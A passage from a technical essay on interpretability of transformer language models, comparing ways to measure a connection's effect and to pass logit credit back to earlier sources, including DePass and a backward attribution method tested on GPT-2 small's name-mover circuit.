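where the variance weights each token by its probability $p_t$, and the average runs over many texts. If the connection affects only one token, the variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 therefore gives 0.00045 on one text. Adding just 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.031, about 70 times as much. The larger contribution matters less because the token had almost no chance anyway.

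A connection's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error when researchers remove it, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. Both helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so size alone can't separate them. Effectiveness separated them better. Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the error by only 0.01 nats, and the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful, though some fairly effective ones were harmful.

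For a winning token, effectiveness is less of a concern than helpfulness. The token has a substantial probability, so a large contribution to its margin usually has an effect. But that contribution could favour the right answer on this text by accident and hurt on most others. We can't tell from one prediction, because helpfulness is an average over many. The one-layer model has no final norm and only 2.9 million parameters, so it isn't clear how common such accidents are in large models.

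Contributions that don't favour any particular answer may also be routine processing rather than noise. Oskin found that a fixed linear map of the incoming residual stream accounts for 74 percent of what a typical layer adds. (His measure is a square root, so the share of squared length is 55 percent.) When he replaced one layer's output with the map's, the model still predicted the same token in a median of 92 percent of cases. A layer can apply the same transformation to every text and still do something later layers depend on, such as moving information to where they can use it.

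### Passing credit back to earlier sources

Two recent methods try to give earlier sources their share of the credit. Both hold parts of the computation fixed at their values from the run, which makes the model close to linear and lets credit pass through it. They differ in how they treat attention and neurons.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual stream into components, for example one per input token, and carries each one forward through the remaining layers separately. It holds the norms' scales and the attention weights at their original values, so the norms and attention heads act linearly on each component. The components' final contributions to the logit add up to the whole logit.

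For the prompt "The capital of France is", the contributions to the "Paris" logit were 8.9 from "capital", 5.1 from "France" and at most 1.2 from any other token. The absolute participation ratio of the six published values is 2.9, which is an effective count of the contributing input tokens. Direct logit attribution can't provide this count because it assigns the logit to whichever component last wrote it to the residual stream.

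The MLPs are harder, because a neuron's activation is a nonlinear function of its whole input. Hong and colleagues keep the activation fixed and divide the neuron's output among the components. If component $m$ adds $a_m$ to the neuron's input, its share is

$$\frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}} .$$

They describe the rule as heuristic in origin. If three components contribute 2, 0 and −1 to a neuron's input, the rule gives them shares of 84, 11 and 4 percent. The second component gets credit although it added nothing, and the third although it lowered the input.

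This rule also depends on how finely we split the components. If we divide the component that added nothing into ten parts that each add nothing, the first component's share falls from 84 to 42 percent. A participation ratio based on these shares would change too.

Hong and colleagues defend the rule by pointing to its results. They ranked the input tokens of factual prompts and masked the top tenth. The probability of the answer fell by 81 percent when they ranked tokens with this rule, and by 59 percent when they instead divided each neuron's output in proportion to its inputs. This is evidence that the rule ranks tokens well, but it doesn't establish that the amounts it assigns to them are right.

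DePass also gives no credit for determining where a head attends, because it fixes the attention weights. In the name task, some heads act mainly by steering the name movers' attention toward "Mary". DePass would credit whatever supplied the name but not this steering.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also credits the sources that determine where a head attends. Its method starts from direct logit attribution and works backward. It first divides each head's credit among the token positions the head combined, and each MLP's credit among its neurons. It then passes the credit for each position or neuron to the earlier sources that contributed to it. For a head, a third goes to the sources of the information it copied. The other two thirds go to the sources that determined its attention, split equally between those at the attending position and those at the attended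 position.

Chen and colleagues chose the equal thirds rather than measuring them, and they also chose how to handle cancellation. Dividing credit in proportion to signed inputs can produce enormous shares when the inputs nearly cancel, so they don't let the divisor fall below 0.8 times the absolute total. Suppose a step has the five values from the earlier margin, −0.4, 0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and 0.8. Their sum is 0.8 and their absolute total is 4.0, so the divisor is 3.2 instead of 0.8. The shares then add up to only 25 percent, and the other 75 percent of the credit is lost. Whenever the cancellation ratio is below 0.8, a step passes on a fraction of its credit equal to that ratio divided by 0.8. Chen and colleagues report that their results change little under other settings.

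The method does recover known circuits. Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the name movers in GPT-2 small over 100 prompts. The steering heads appeared every time among the sources that affected what the name movers looked for, with a median rank of 1, but only 48 percent of the time among the sources that affected the positions the name movers attended to, with a median rank of 10. This matches what Wang and colleagues found by experiment.

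The traced credit is still not a causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, whether or not it repeated a name. Chen and colleagues noticed this only by comparing the prompts with matched sentences in which no name repeats. In the matched sentences, the known circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency of those in the first layer hardly changed. They conclude that the first layer acts much like a constant bias in this task. The comparison requires a matched prompt that removes the task but keeps the rest of the sentence the same, and they had none for the second circuit they tested, which compares numbers.
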